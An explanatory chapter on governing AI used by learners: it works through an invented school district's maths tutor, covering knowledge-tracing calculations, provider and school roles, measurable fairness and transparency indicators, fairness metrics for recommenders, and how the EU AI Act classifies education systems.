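# Governing AI in education: principles, audits, law and enforcement for systems that learners use

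## Learner-facing AI and the parties responsible for it

Learner-facing AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to produce output for learners directly or to make decisions about them. Examples include a maths tutor that picks the next exercise, a program that marks essays, and one that watches students through a webcam during an exam. A lesson-planning assistant that only the teacher sees is not learner-facing. Much of this software offers personalisation, which means using data about a learner to choose that learner's content, pace, feedback or recommendations. Governing learner-facing AI involves setting limits on what the software may do, checking that it stays within them, and making somebody answerable to the learner when it does not.

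Students already commonly use AI. In the 2025 round of PISA, its international study of 15-year-olds, the OECD found that 46% of students in its member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that only 14% never or almost never use them for schoolwork.

Schools' written rules lag well behind their use of AI. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 US school principals. By June 2025, 90% had teachers using generative AI (software that produces text or images on request), but 58% had no written policy on it. Almost all existing policies cover plagiarism and academic honesty, which are rules for pupils, not for the product. In a student survey reported by eSchool News (2026), only about a third said their school had a schoolwide policy. Campos and Singleton also found that 76% of schools had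 no licence for an AI tutoring product, so much of what pupils use is probably software that no school chose or signed a contract for, and that school procurement rules do not cover.

### What each kind of system decides

Adaptive practice software predicts what a learner has already mastered and uses that prediction to choose the next exercise and decide when the learner may leave a topic. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) also describes automated graders and at-risk flags as predictive systems. A grader predicts the score and comments that a human marker would give, so if the marks it learned from were harsh on pupils writing in a second language, its own marks will tend to be harsh on them too. An at-risk flag predicts that a learner will stop using the platform or do badly in the next test, and it may alert a teacher or trigger automatic help.

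A tutoring chatbot controls what it explains, how large a hint it gives and whether it provides the answer. It generates each reply anew with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations, so nobody at the school has read the explanation before the pupil does. Pesek (2026), in *Rethinking Education Governance in the Age of AI*, gives this as one reason why older arrangements for approving teaching material are poorly suited to these chatbots.

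A course recommender determines which courses a learner sees and in what order. Exam monitoring software picks out students who look suspicious, typically by recording the webcam and screen and flagging events, such as a second face in the picture, for a person to review.

The stakes for learners vary widely. A poor hint wastes a few minutes, while a wrong accusation of cheating can lose a pupil a qualification. Teachers already capture part of this difference by distinguishing formative from summative assessment. Formative assessment takes place during learning, guides the next step and does not count towards a grade. Summative assessment counts towards a grade, a certificate or a decision about progression. Software can easily shift between the two because the same stored answers can serve both, and the distinction has legal consequences under the EU's AI Act.

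A hypothetical school district buys a maths tutor with a chat function for 8,000 pupils aged 11 to 14. The tutor picks exercises, and the chat answers questions about them. The tutor can also produce a score at the end of each unit, which a school may count towards the term grade. Doing so turns a practice tool into a summative one. The vendor wrote the exercise-picking software but rents the language model behind the chat from a larger firm. The vendor also sells the same product directly to adults as an online course with a certificate.

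### How the tutor picks the next exercise

The designers of an adaptive tutor break the subject into skills, such as adding fractions with different denominators, and tag each exercise with the skills it needs. After every answer, the software updates its estimate of whether the learner has the skill, compares that estimate with a cutoff called the mastery threshold, and selects an exercise that needs at least one skill still below the threshold. *Visualizing Intelligent Tutor Interactions for Responsive Pedagogy* (2024) describes this process in Apprentice Tutors, a web-based system that keeps giving problems until the estimates for all the relevant skills are high enough.

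A widely used way of making the estimate is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which treats a skill as something the learner either has or lacks. It needs four numbers. Suppose that for one skill in the maths tutor they are:

- a 40% chance that the pupil has the skill at the start
- a 10% chance of picking it up at each attempt
- a 10% chance of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a pupil who has the skill
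- a 20% chance of a lucky guess from a pupil who lacks it

Among pupils at that starting point, 36% would have the skill and answer correctly (0.40 × 0.90), and another 12% would lack it and guess right (0.60 × 0.20). A right answer therefore raises the estimate to 0.36 ÷ 0.48, or 75%, and allowing for learning brings it to 77.5%. A second right answer raises it to 94.5% and a third to 98.9%. If the third answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to about 72%.

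Whether the pupil moves on now depends on the threshold. The tutoring system Lynnette sets it at 95%, according to *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025), so our pupil needs the third right answer, though two would have been enough at 94%. The same paper describes a rule for choosing the next problem, called Mastery Easy, which selects the problem with the lowest estimated difficulty that includes at least one unmastered skill.

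The meaning of the 95% cutoff depends on the model that produces the estimate, even though the cutoff looks like an educational standard. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with neural models, which learn patterns from many learners' answers. The Bayesian method estimates the probability that the learner has mastered the skill, while the neural models estimate the probability that the next answer will be right. In the invented figures above, the pupil with three right answers has a mastery estimate of 98.9%, but the chance of a correct next answer is only about 89%, because of slips. If the provider switched to an accurate neural model and kept the 95% cutoff, no pupil could pass, because even a pupil who has certainly mastered the skill slips one time in ten. Meng and colleagues looked for the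 best threshold in 30 instructional settings and found no single cutoff that was consistently appropriate. A school learns little from a vendor's mastery threshold unless it also asks what the number measures.

Kizilcec and Lee trace unfairness in such systems to how learners are measured, how the model is built, and what is done with its predictions. All three problems occur in the maths tutor. Measurement goes wrong when a pupil who grew up with decimal commas types 0,5 and the software, which accepts only 0.5, marks the answer wrong. The software may also record slow reading of a word problem as weakness in fractions.

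The model itself contains assumptions about how people learn. In the example, every pupil gets the same 10% allowance for learning after every attempt, right or wrong. A pupil who learns more slowly than that is credited with progress they haven't made and moves on too soon, while a faster pupil repeats work. Kizilcec and Lee mention a study by Doroudi and Brunskill that compared how a tutoring system served fast and slow learners.

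Kizilcec and Lee note that software can act on a prediction by skipping a module, with or without telling the student. A student who does not know about the skip has no reason to object to it. Once the unit score counts toward the term grade, an error that previously only wasted some practice time appears on a school report.

### Who can change what

The provider of an AI system is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. We also call the provider a vendor when it sells to a school. The deployer is the school, college or platform that uses the system under its own authority. In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) suggest sorting out these roles by taking one concrete decision at a time and asking who can initiate, veto or override it. For the maths tutor in schools, the answers would look roughly like this.

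| Party | What it can do | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Choose and update the model, set the threshold, decide what each screen shows | Know a pupil's circumstances, or decide what counts towards a school's grades |
| Deployer (the district and its schools) | Buy or refuse the product, adjust the settings on offer, switch the unit score off, end the contract | Inspect or retrain the model |
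| Teacher | Assign other work, talk to the pupil, change a score if the product allows it | Change how the software arrives at an estimate |
| Learner and parent | Ask questions, complain, sometimes opt out | See the estimate, or choose a different product |
| Regulator | Demand documents, investigate and impose penalties within its legal powers | Watch daily use; it tends to arrive after a complaint |

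A parent who thinks a unit score is wrong goes to the school, because the school issued the grade. The teacher can see the pupil's answers and the score, but not the slip and guess rates used to calculate it. The district can write to the provider, which may explain the software that picks the exercises or may treat it as a trade secret. If the problem began with a misleading explanation in the chat, the provider has to ask the firm whose model it rents, and that firm may have changed the model since.

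Pesek describes a general pattern in which a few large firms control the development of AI models, the effects appear in individual classrooms, and it becomes unclear who is accountable. The paper relies on theory and existing literature, without new measurements, but institutions that tried to correct a vendor's model have also found that their control is limited. Schools still have some power. A district can refuse a product or leave the unit score off, and before signing it can negotiate for information and controls that it will not get afterwards.

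Some deployers are better placed than others to meet their responsibilities. Campos and Singleton built an index of how far schools support AI use with policies, training and tools, and found that schools with more disadvantaged pupils score somewhat lower. Among traditional public schools, district size accounted for about 36% of the gap, and spending per pupil explained little more. A large district can probably spare someone to read a contract closely. If a law places the same duties on every deployer, small deployers will find it harder to comply.

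Giving learners more control is at best a partial answer. Apprentice Tutors lets learners choose a type of problem instead of accepting the adaptive selection, so designers can build in a veto. But Borchers and colleagues describe an experiment with a self-directed Python course in which more choice and better information went with higher engagement and motivation, without any gain in learning. The researchers who ran it attributed the lack of learning gains to the extra burden of making decisions, which is unlikely to be lighter for an 11-year-old.

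For the adult version of the maths course, the table would have two fewer rows because the company is both provider and deployer and there is no teacher. An adult who disputes a certificate result has to take it up with the company that built the grader, or go to a regulator or a court.

### From principle to sanction

Suppose the district's AI policy includes the sentence "AI tools used in our schools will be fair and transparent." Nobody can enforce it because it doesn't define a breach. If the tutor moves dyslexic pupils on too early, the district can point to its policy and the company to its product description, but the parents have no specific commitment to hold either of them to.

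The sentence states a principle. To make it enforceable, the district would have to add a testable requirement, the evidence that would show whether it is met, the party that must meet it, and a sanction for failure. For transparency in the maths tutor, the requirement might be that the pupil and the teacher can see which answers led to each skipped module or unit score. The evidence would be a log of skips and scores, from which the district would check a sample each term. The provider would have to build the display and keep the log. If either were missing, the unit score would stay switched off and the district would withhold part of the fee.

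Published proposals often supply some of these links. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools*, a commentary from a US think tank, starts from five principles: transparency, accountability, human review, equity and monitoring. It then asks for a public inventory of every algorithm, decision logs that districts keep for at least five years, and contract payments that depend on documented gains in learning or efficiency. A product would also have to meet preset learning and equity benchmarks before it spread to more classrooms. Vendors would therefore face real sanctions, because they would be paid less and could not expand if their products fell short. The commentary sets no sanctions for districts that neglect their own duties. If a district kept no logs, the parent with a disputed score would find out only on asking to see them.

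## Turning principles into testable requirements

The district's sentence about fair and transparent tools would fit easily into the international guidance on AI in education. In *Governing AI in Education*, Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues compared texts dating from 2018 to September 2025 from UNESCO, the OECD, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Council of Europe, the European Union and the main standards bodies. They coded every text for the same topics, including data governance, assessment, teacher training and procurement, and found broad agreement. These bodies want AI in education to respect human rights and keep people in charge, with safeguards for transparency, accountability and children's data.

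The organisations differ mostly in emphasis. UNESCO's 2023 guidance on generative AI stresses human agency, inclusion and equity, and encourages schools to redesign assessments instead of relying on software that detects AI writing. UNICEF bases its nine requirements for child-centred AI on the Convention on the Rights of the Child. It is particularly concerned about profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The OECD reports that governments worry most about privacy, accuracy, transparency and bias, and in many countries also about people losing skills. The European Commission's ethical guidelines for educators, first issued in 2022 and updated in 2026, address teachers directly. The 2022 edition puts many of its points as questions for a school to discuss. These are useful in a staff meeting, but they don't set criteria that a product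 could pass or fail.

### The missing indicators

Chumachenko and colleagues found a persistent lack of education-specific indicators, which are things a school can count or measure to check whether a product meets a principle. UNESCO calls for evaluation, the OECD notes the need for indicators, and UNICEF wants monitoring of the effects on children, but districts still have no agreed measure of how much learning, equity or wellbeing is enough. Chumachenko and colleagues recommend that international organisations and standards bodies agree on shared indicators and evaluation methods, which should also cover teachers' workload and accessibility.

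General standards do not fill this gap. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. A provider can follow it by assigning roles, documenting risks and reviewing its controls. Chumachenko and colleagues expect this to improve record-keeping but warn of "compliance minimalism" if nobody adds education-specific indicators and outside evaluation. For example, the company behind the maths tutor could keep excellent records while the tutor moves pupils on before they can add fractions.

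### Five steps from principle to requirement

Until shared indicators exist, a district can write its own for the product in front of it:

1. State the principle as a claim about particular people using this product.
2. Choose an indicator.
3. Set a threshold that separates a pass from a failure.
4. Name the evidence and who collects it.
5. Name the party that has to put a failure right.

People are likely to argue most about step 2, because two reasonable indicators for one principle can conflict. For example, to be fair to pupils who are learning maths in a second language, the district could require the tutor to give them as much practice as everyone else, or to make sure they know the material equally well when they leave a topic. If these pupils need extra practice because word problems take them longer to decode, the tutor cannot do both. Our district chooses equal mastery because it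 bought the tutor to adapt to pupils. Its indicator is the share of pupils who pass a five-question paper test two weeks after the tutor moves them on. The threshold is a gap of at most 5 percentage points between second-language pupils and the rest. Teachers write the test because the district wants to check the tutor's own estimate of mastery.

The threshold also has to suit the evidence. If about 80% of pupils pass, a random sample of 100 second-language pupils has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is too wide for judging a 5-point gap. Testing 250 of them narrows the margin to about 5 points, before any allowance for uncertainty in the other group's result. The district will probably have to pool several terms of results or accept a looser threshold. (Comparing the software's error rates by group is a separate check, with difficulties of its own.)

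For transparency, the district already has an indicator, whether the tutor displays the answers behind each skip or score, and a log to check it against. The threshold can be 100% because the display is either there or missing. But an 11-year-old may not understand even a complete display, so the district adds a second indicator. Staff ask 30 pupils why the tutor moved them on, and at least 24 must give an answer that matches the log.

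Pupil satisfaction would be a poor indicator of transparency, because a tutoring system with better explanations may well draw more complaints. *Equality of Learning Opportunity via Individual Fairness in Personalized Recommendations* (Marras, Boratto and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Abdi and others added explanations to an educational recommender. Learners became more engaged and thought the system more effective, but they also felt more unfairly treated because they disagreed with its model of their competence.

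Learner agency, meaning the pupil's control over what happens, is harder to measure. The Python course that Borchers and colleagues describe offered more choice without any gain in learning, so the district tests one specific power instead of counting the choices on the screen. A pupil can ask for more practice before moving on, or ask to return to a skipped topic, and the tutor must comply unless a teacher has locked the sequence. Staff log in as invented pupils and make 20 such requests, all of which must work. How often real pupils use the option should not decide the result, because a pupil who never asks may be content. But if hardly any of the 8,000 pupils ever ask, someone should check whether they can find the option.

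| Principle | Indicator | Threshold | Evidence | Who puts a failure right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Pass rate two weeks after the tutor moves a pupil on, second-language pupils against the rest | Gap of at most 5 points | Paper test that teachers write and mark | Provider changes the model; district arranges extra teaching meanwhile |
| Transparency | Skips and scores that appear with the answers behind them | All | Sample of logs against screens | Provider |
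| Transparency | Pupils who can explain why the tutor moved them on | 24 out of 30 | Short interviews by school staff | Provider rewrites the display |
| Agency | Requests for more practice, or for a skipped topic, that the tutor honours | All, unless a teacher has locked the sequence | 20 trials from test accounts | Provider |

The district chose every figure in the table, and another district could defend different ones.

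### Principles as scores from 0 to 1

Online platforms that recommend courses to thousands of learners need indicators that a computer can calculate for every list of recommendations. Marras and colleagues developed such indicators from writing about curriculum design, choosing principles that a platform could measure with data it usually holds. They score each list from 0 to 1 on each of seven principles.

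| Principle | What should earn a high score |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | Subjects in the same proportions as in the learner's past courses |
| Validity (freshness) | Recent updates |
| Learnability | An even spread of levels, from beginner upwards |
| Variety | Several formats per course, out of video, article, e-book and podcast |
| Quality | High ratings from learners |
| Manageability | Small enrolments |
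| Affordability | Low fees |

Learnability is 1 minus the Gini index of the number of courses at each level in the list. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all shares are equal and rises as they become more unequal. Suppose a platform recommends ten courses, seven for beginners, two intermediate and one advanced. The differences between each pair of these counts are 5, 6 and 1, which add up to 12. Dividing 12 by the number of levels times the number of courses (3 × 10 = 30) gives a Gini index of 0.4, so learnability is 0.6.

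Familiarity is 1 minus the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. It runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose that 80% of a learner's past courses were in maths and 20% in programming, and that the platform now offers half of each. For each subject, multiply the old share by the new one and take the square root:

- maths: √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632
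- programming: √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316

The two add up to 0.949 after rounding, which is 0.051 short of 1. The distance is the square root of 0.051, about 0.23, so familiarity is about 0.77. A list of only maths would score lower, at 0.68, because it would contain no programming.

The platform sets a target for each principle and can give some principles more weight than others. Marras and colleagues measure how close a learner's list comes to these targets with a score they call consistency, which is 1 minus the average gap. In the experiments every target was 1, so with full and equal weights consistency is the average of the seven scores.

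Equality of learning opportunity is 1 minus the Gini index of consistency across all learners. This number is not enough by itself. If three learners have consistencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, equality is about 0.91. If all three have 0.3, equality is a perfect 1, although each learner is worse off. Marras and colleagues therefore want a recommender to have both high consistency and high equality, while respecting each learner's interests.

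Re-ranking raises the scores by rearranging the courses the recommender proposes, without changing the recommender itself. It fills the new list one place at a time. For each candidate course, it combines the recommender's prediction of how relevant the course will be to this learner with a measure of how consistent the list would be if that course were added. A setting called λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is the weight given to consistency, and relevance gets the rest.

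Suppose course A has a relevance of 0.9 and would bring the list's consistency to 0.5, while course B has a relevance of 0.7 and would bring it to 0.8. With λ at 0.25, A scores 0.80 and ranks above B, which scores 0.725, but raising λ to 0.5 puts B first, with 0.75 to A's 0.70. By setting λ, the platform's owner decides how much weight the platform's principles get relative to a learner's predicted interests.

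### What the re-ranking achieved

Marras and colleagues used COCO, a public dataset from an online course platform with 43,045 courses and about 4.1 million learners, though they describe it as covering more than 40,000 learners and 30,000 courses. Their experiment included only learners with enough ratings, which left 43,021 learners and 24,321 courses. They ran ten algorithms, including two simple baselines that recommended courses at random or by popularity. Each algorithm learned from ratings up to a date in June 2017 and recommended ten courses per learner. The researchers then compared these recommendations with the courses that learners later rated.

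Before re-ranking, the algorithms served learners unequally, especially those trained only on enrolment records. Popular courses tended to be fresh and well rated, but a list of them scored low on familiarity, learnability, variety and affordability. Quality varied little between algorithms, probably because learners on this platform nearly always give high ratings. Equal quality scores give a school little assurance if almost every course has nearly the same rating.

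Algorithms with higher average consistency also had more equal consistency across learners. This may partly be because scores cannot exceed 1, which leaves learners near that limit less room to differ. Even so, a platform can improve each learner's list separately and expect equality to rise, without comparing all its learners at once.

Re-ranking raised both consistency and equality, as expected from a procedure that selects courses by their consistency. The more informative result is the loss of personalisation, which Marras and colleagues describe as negligible. They measured it with NDCG, a standard accuracy score that is higher when courses the learner later chose appear near the top of the list. They plot the loss for each algorithm and setting but give no overall figure.

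The plots support the description "negligible" better for some algorithms than for others. As λ rose, two algorithms that recommend courses similar to those a learner already took lost the most accuracy, though they had been by far the most accurate to begin with. Most of the others lost little, but they had less accuracy to lose. Losses were also large where an algorithm gave nearly all courses a relevance close to zero, because a small gain in consistency was then enough to reorder the whole list. A platform would need to test this on its own recommender before promising learners that fairness won't make their recommendations less accurate.

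At the same λ, consistency and equality rose more when the weights favoured the principles with the largest shortfalls. But in the first version of the paper, equal weights gave the largest improvement for any given loss of accuracy. A platform whose main aim is to keep recommendations relevant might therefore prefer equal weights.

Re-ranking improved familiarity, variety and affordability the most, but slightly lowered quality with most algorithms. In the published example of one learner's list, five of the original ten courses stayed and five were replaced. The average fee fell from about 153 to about 59 in the platform's currency. Nine of the original courses were labelled "all levels" and one was for beginners, while the new list had four for all levels, four for beginners and two intermediate. The courses on the new list were also somewhat older. A free beginner course with 414,169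 learners went to the top, which is odd because the method rewards small classes.

Marras and colleagues tested their recommendations on past data without showing them to learners, and they acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether people would accept the new recommendations or learn more from them. *Enabling cross-continent provider fairness in educational recommender systems* (Gómez, Shui Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which shares Boratto and Ramos with the earlier project, examines whether recommenders treat course providers fairly across continents. A platform could treat learners equally and still rarely recommend courses from one part of the world. The study widens the question of who deserves fair treatment, but the effect on learning remains unknown.

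### When a formula contradicts its principle

A formula can reverse the principle it is supposed to express. In the October 2020 revision of their preprint, Marras and colleagues calculate a course's freshness by dividing the time since its last update by the age of the platform. They say that a score near 0 means the course is obsolete and a score near 1 means it is fresh. But on a ten-year-old platform, a course updated today would score 0 and one last updated a year ago would score 0.1. Subtracting the result from 1 would fix the formula.

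Three other formulas in that revision have the same problem. As printed, they give a course with top ratings 0 for quality, the smallest class 0 for manageability and a free course 0 for affordability. These are probably misprints, because re-ranking made the example learner's list cheaper, which would be hard to explain if the software had favoured high fees. But a company that copied the printed formulas into its product would steer learners towards stale, expensive and badly rated courses while its dashboard showed rising scores.

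An auditor can catch this kind of mistake in minutes by trying cases where everyone knows the right answer. For example, a free course should get the best possible score for affordability. If the maths tutor's fairness figure improves when every second-language pupil fails the paper test, the subtraction is the wrong way round.

A formula that runs in the right direction but measures the wrong thing is harder to notice. Marras and colleagues define learnability as whether the courses suit the learner's ability, but they measure how evenly the list covers the levels. A list of ten beginner courses might serve a complete beginner best, but with three levels it would score 0.33, the lowest possible score. The researchers chose a mix of levels because course platforms often do not record quiz and exam results, and a mix would probably give each learner something suitable. The maths tutor records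 every answer, so the district has no reason to accept such a rough substitute from its provider.

Freshness has a similar weakness. Marras and colleagues acknowledge that a course on foundational material, such as adding fractions, does not necessarily benefit from a recent update. Once recommendations depend on the freshness score, a provider also has a reason to change a sentence every month so that an old course looks new.

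### Value choices inside the numbers

Some critics object to turning principles into testable requirements at all. They argue that a number makes a moral choice look like a technical one, and that measuring what software does distracts from the injustice around it. Setting a test does involve a moral choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, people widely accept that children's educational opportunities ought to be equal but disagree substantially about what this means and requires. The maths district faced that disagreement when it had to choose between equal practice and equal mastery. Someone who sees only the result, "gap: 4 points, pass", won't know that the district made this choice.

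Setting the course recommender's familiarity target at 1 assumes that learners should get more of what they have already taken. Someone who avoided maths because of poor teaching at school would be scored as if they had simply preferred other subjects. A company that earns its money from course fees also has an obvious reason to give the affordability principle little weight. Marras and colleagues leave open how a platform should reconcile its business goals with its educational ones.

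Averages over individuals can also hide which learners are served worse. Suppose that 90 learners have a consistency of 0.8 and ten have 0.6. Equality is then about 0.98, whether the ten are a random mix or all of the platform's blind learners. Marras and colleagues ignored groups because platforms often have no data on race or gender, and because a system can treat two groups equally on average while treating some individuals in them very badly. Those are good reasons to measure individuals, but a platform that knows which learners use a screen reader should also look at their scores separately.

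On the structural part of the objection, Marras and colleagues cite the philosopher Kirsten Meyer, who wrote in 2016 that demanding only equal learning opportunities is dangerous. People may attribute avoidable differences in results to talent and effort, or justify social inequality on the grounds that everyone had the same chance. In the maths district, one pupil might have a quiet room and a laptop while another shares a phone with two siblings. The tutor may treat their answers identically. If the fairness figure stays within 5 points, the district might even use it to defend closing the homework club that was helping the second pupil keep up.

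The usual reply is that a system has thresholds even if nobody has written them down. The maths tutor's provider had chosen a mastery cutoff before anyone in the district asked about fairness. If staff see a 9-point gap and do nothing, they have in practice accepted it without having to defend it. If there is a written limit of 5 points, parents can argue that it is too loose or that it covers the wrong pupils, which is harder to do when the requirement only says "fair".

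This seems right as a defence of writing the number down, but it does not answer Meyer's concern, because a district can publish every threshold it uses and still measure nothing outside the software. It also does not settle who should choose the principles and trade-offs. Marras and colleagues leave that to the platform's owners and other stakeholders, and they put off asking learners about their own idea of fairness until later research. A district is better placed to ask, and it can put the choice between equal practice and equal mastery to pupils and parents before it adopts the 5-point limit. It can then record beside the limit who chose it, why, and what it leaves out, starting with whether each pupil has a device and somewhere to work.

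## Classifying a system under the EU AI Act

The limits in the district's table bind the provider only if the district writes them into a contract. In the European Union, the law imposes further duties regardless of the contract. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places its strictest remaining duties on high-risk systems. Its high-risk list includes four uses in education. Suppose the maths district is in an EU country.

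The provider has to classify its product before putting it on the market. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, can challenge the answer. For learner-facing AI there are four questions, in this order:

1. Does the system infer learners' emotions? If so, the Act bans it, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety.
2. Does the provider intend it for one of the four education uses in point 3 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses? If not, it is not high-risk as an education system.
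3. If it is on the list, does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) fit?
4. If one fits, does the system profile people? Profiling cancels the exception.

Software that doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI falls outside all four. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A timer that unlocks an exercise after ten minutes doesn't do this. The tutor's mastery estimate probably counts as AI, and the language model behind the chat certainly does.

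The most detailed guidance comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission released for comment on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not adopted a final version, so it could still change any of the draft's classifications. Secure Privacy, a vendor, reports in a blog post that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2027 as the legal deadline.

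### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5 has banned systems that infer emotions in educational institutions since February 2025. An AI tutor that analyses a pupil's face for signs of boredom is illegal, even with parental consent. A system that reads emotions for medical or safety reasons is exempt from the ban but is still high-risk under the Act's separate heading for biometrics.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit the ban on inferring emotions to biometric inferences, although the ban's own wording contains no such limit. The Commission treats an inference from facial expression, posture or keystrokes as biometric, but not one from the content of typed text. On that reading, the tutor's chat may offer an easier exercise to a pupil who types "I hate fractions", but it must not infer from the rhythm of the typing that the pupil is frustrated.

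### The four education uses

The draft gives examples on both sides of the line for each use.

| Use in Annex III, point 3 | High-risk | Outside the listed use |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Deciding admission, or assigning people to institutions or courses | Software that evaluates applications, or allocates pupils to public schools | A chatbot that answers general questions about admission |
| (b) Evaluating learning outcomes | A grader for tests that count towards a final grade | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the learner uses |
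| (c) Assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access | A tool that places new students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | A tool that suggests courses to students from interests they enter themselves |
| (d) Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Webcam and keystroke monitoring of an exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

The Commission reads "educational institution" broadly. It includes public and private bodies, online teaching and adult education, so the company behind the adult maths course may well be one. (Tools that learners pick up by their own choice mostly fall outside, unless they lead to a recognised credential.)

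The exam-monitoring category covers only software that both watches students and detects prohibited behaviour during a supervised test that leads to a grade. The Commission excludes plagiarism checks on homework and essays because students write them unsupervised. This boundary follows the Act's words "during tests" more than the size of the harm, since a false accusation over an essay can hurt a student as much as a false flag in an exam.

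Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which means the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a brochure shows teachers grading with the product, the European Commission would treat grading as an intended use even if the terms of service forbid it. It would also treat high-risk uses as intended for a general chatbot sold for every purpose, unless the provider has consistently ruled them out.

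### The exceptions, and how profiling cancels them

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it does no more than one of these things:

- a narrow procedural task, such as averaging a teacher's marks with fixed weights
- improving the result of finished human work, such as spotting ambiguous wording in an exam paper the teacher has written
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as a sudden change in how a teacher marks, for a person to review
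- preparing for an assessment, such as drafting questions that a teacher can use to judge whether a student is ready for a course

A system does not qualify for an exception just because a teacher approves its output. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider can't also use it to avoid those duties. A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasons before the product goes on sale and register the system in an EU database, which a district can check before buying.

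A system that profiles people cannot use the exception. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the tutor's mastery estimate clearly meets it because it evaluates what one pupil can do. The European Commission expects that systems in the listed education uses will often profile people. But profiling does not make a system high-risk by itself, so a tutor that falls outside the four uses stays outside them even if it profiles its pupils closely.

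One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with this rule. A proctor sees a student looking away from the screen and asks an AI system to confirm or dispel the suspicion. The system compares the student's keystrokes and mouse movements with known patterns of cheating and reports whether they match. The Commission exempts the system on the ground that it improves finished human work. But the system assesses the behaviour of one identifiable student, and the proctor has not yet reached a decision, so an exam board that relied on this example would be taking a risk.

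### Does feedback count as evaluating learning outcomes?

For point (b), the Commission distinguishes between summative and formative assessment. A grading system is high-risk if it determines a final grade or an intermediate grade that counts towards it. Point (b) does not cover adaptive systems that adjust difficulty, tutors that give feedback, or dashboards that show teachers how a class is progressing. The Commission reasons that these generally do not make final decisions about a person's educational path.

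The Act does not make that distinction. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the law as amended in 2026, in which point (b) covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive tutor does something very close to this when it uses a pupil's mastery estimate to choose the next exercise. The Commission omits the clause about steering both times it restates point (b).

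Lawmakers presumably meant those words to have some effect, and the main purpose of formative assessment is to steer learning. The Commission lists the automatic choice of remedial modules, adaptive resources and harder content among the uses of an evaluation, three paragraphs before it puts adaptive systems outside the high-risk category. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports the objection of a digital rights group that formative assessment by AI can significantly influence what students achieve and should be high-risk, as summative assessment is. Small decisions add up, so a pupil whom the tutor wrongly holds back for one week on each of ten topics ends the year ten weeks behind, even if the software never gave the pupil a bad grade.

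The Commission can answer that summative results also steer learning. A failed end-of-term test may send a pupil to a remedial course, so the disputed words still cover some cases under the narrow reading. The Act's stated concern is systems that can affect the course of a person's education and career, and one badly chosen exercise rarely does that. High-risk status is also expensive. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs per system for certain high-risk products, which a small maker of practice software might not recover. In *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the e-Assessment Association also argues for proportionate rules and wants the guidance to draw on evidence from organisations that already run digital assessments.

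The broad reading might cover even optional feedback tools, such as one at the University of Duisburg-Essen. *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses* (Metzger, 2026) describes software that compares a student's answers with the teacher's model solution, awards points and returns comments. Of 843 active students, 314 chose to use it, and 175 of those resubmitted at least one exercise. The Commission's draft would treat this as learning support, but the tool evaluates work against a standard, and the points help a student decide whether to try again. If that counts as steering, almost any optional homework helper in a university is high-risk.

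The software in Duisburg leaves the next step to the student, whereas the maths tutor decides when a pupil may leave a topic. The Act's wording fits the tutor much better than the homework helper, and a court could reasonably include the tutor and exclude the homework helper. The Commission's draft excludes both. Regulators will probably start from the Commission's view, as Secure Privacy expects, so a provider of adaptive software can plan on it for now, though the provider could still lose in court.

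### The maths tutor with and without the unit score

With the unit score counting towards the term grade, the tutor is high-risk on either reading because it evaluates learning outcomes. The ban on inferring emotions does not apply, since the tutor does not infer them. The tutor's profiling would rule out the exception for preparatory tasks, which the provider might claim because the teacher decides the grade. The Commission also rejects that claim where software produces a specific evaluation of the case at hand.

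Splitting the product into modules would not help much. If the software that picks exercises supplies the estimates used to calculate the score, the Commission treats it and the scoring software as a single system. The chat could count as a separate system if nothing a pupil writes there affects the score.

Without the score, whether the tutor is high-risk depends on which reading of feedback is correct. On the Commission's reading, a tutor that only picks exercises and answers questions is not high-risk. On the broad reading it is still high-risk, and because it profiles pupils, it cannot qualify for an exception.

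Point (c) may also cover adaptive teaching, because the Commission's description of that use includes software that works out from a student's current knowledge which course or training module to follow next. A tutor that picks another fractions exercise probably falls outside point (c), but one that moved 12-year-olds on to the following year's course would be much closer to the placement tools in the table.

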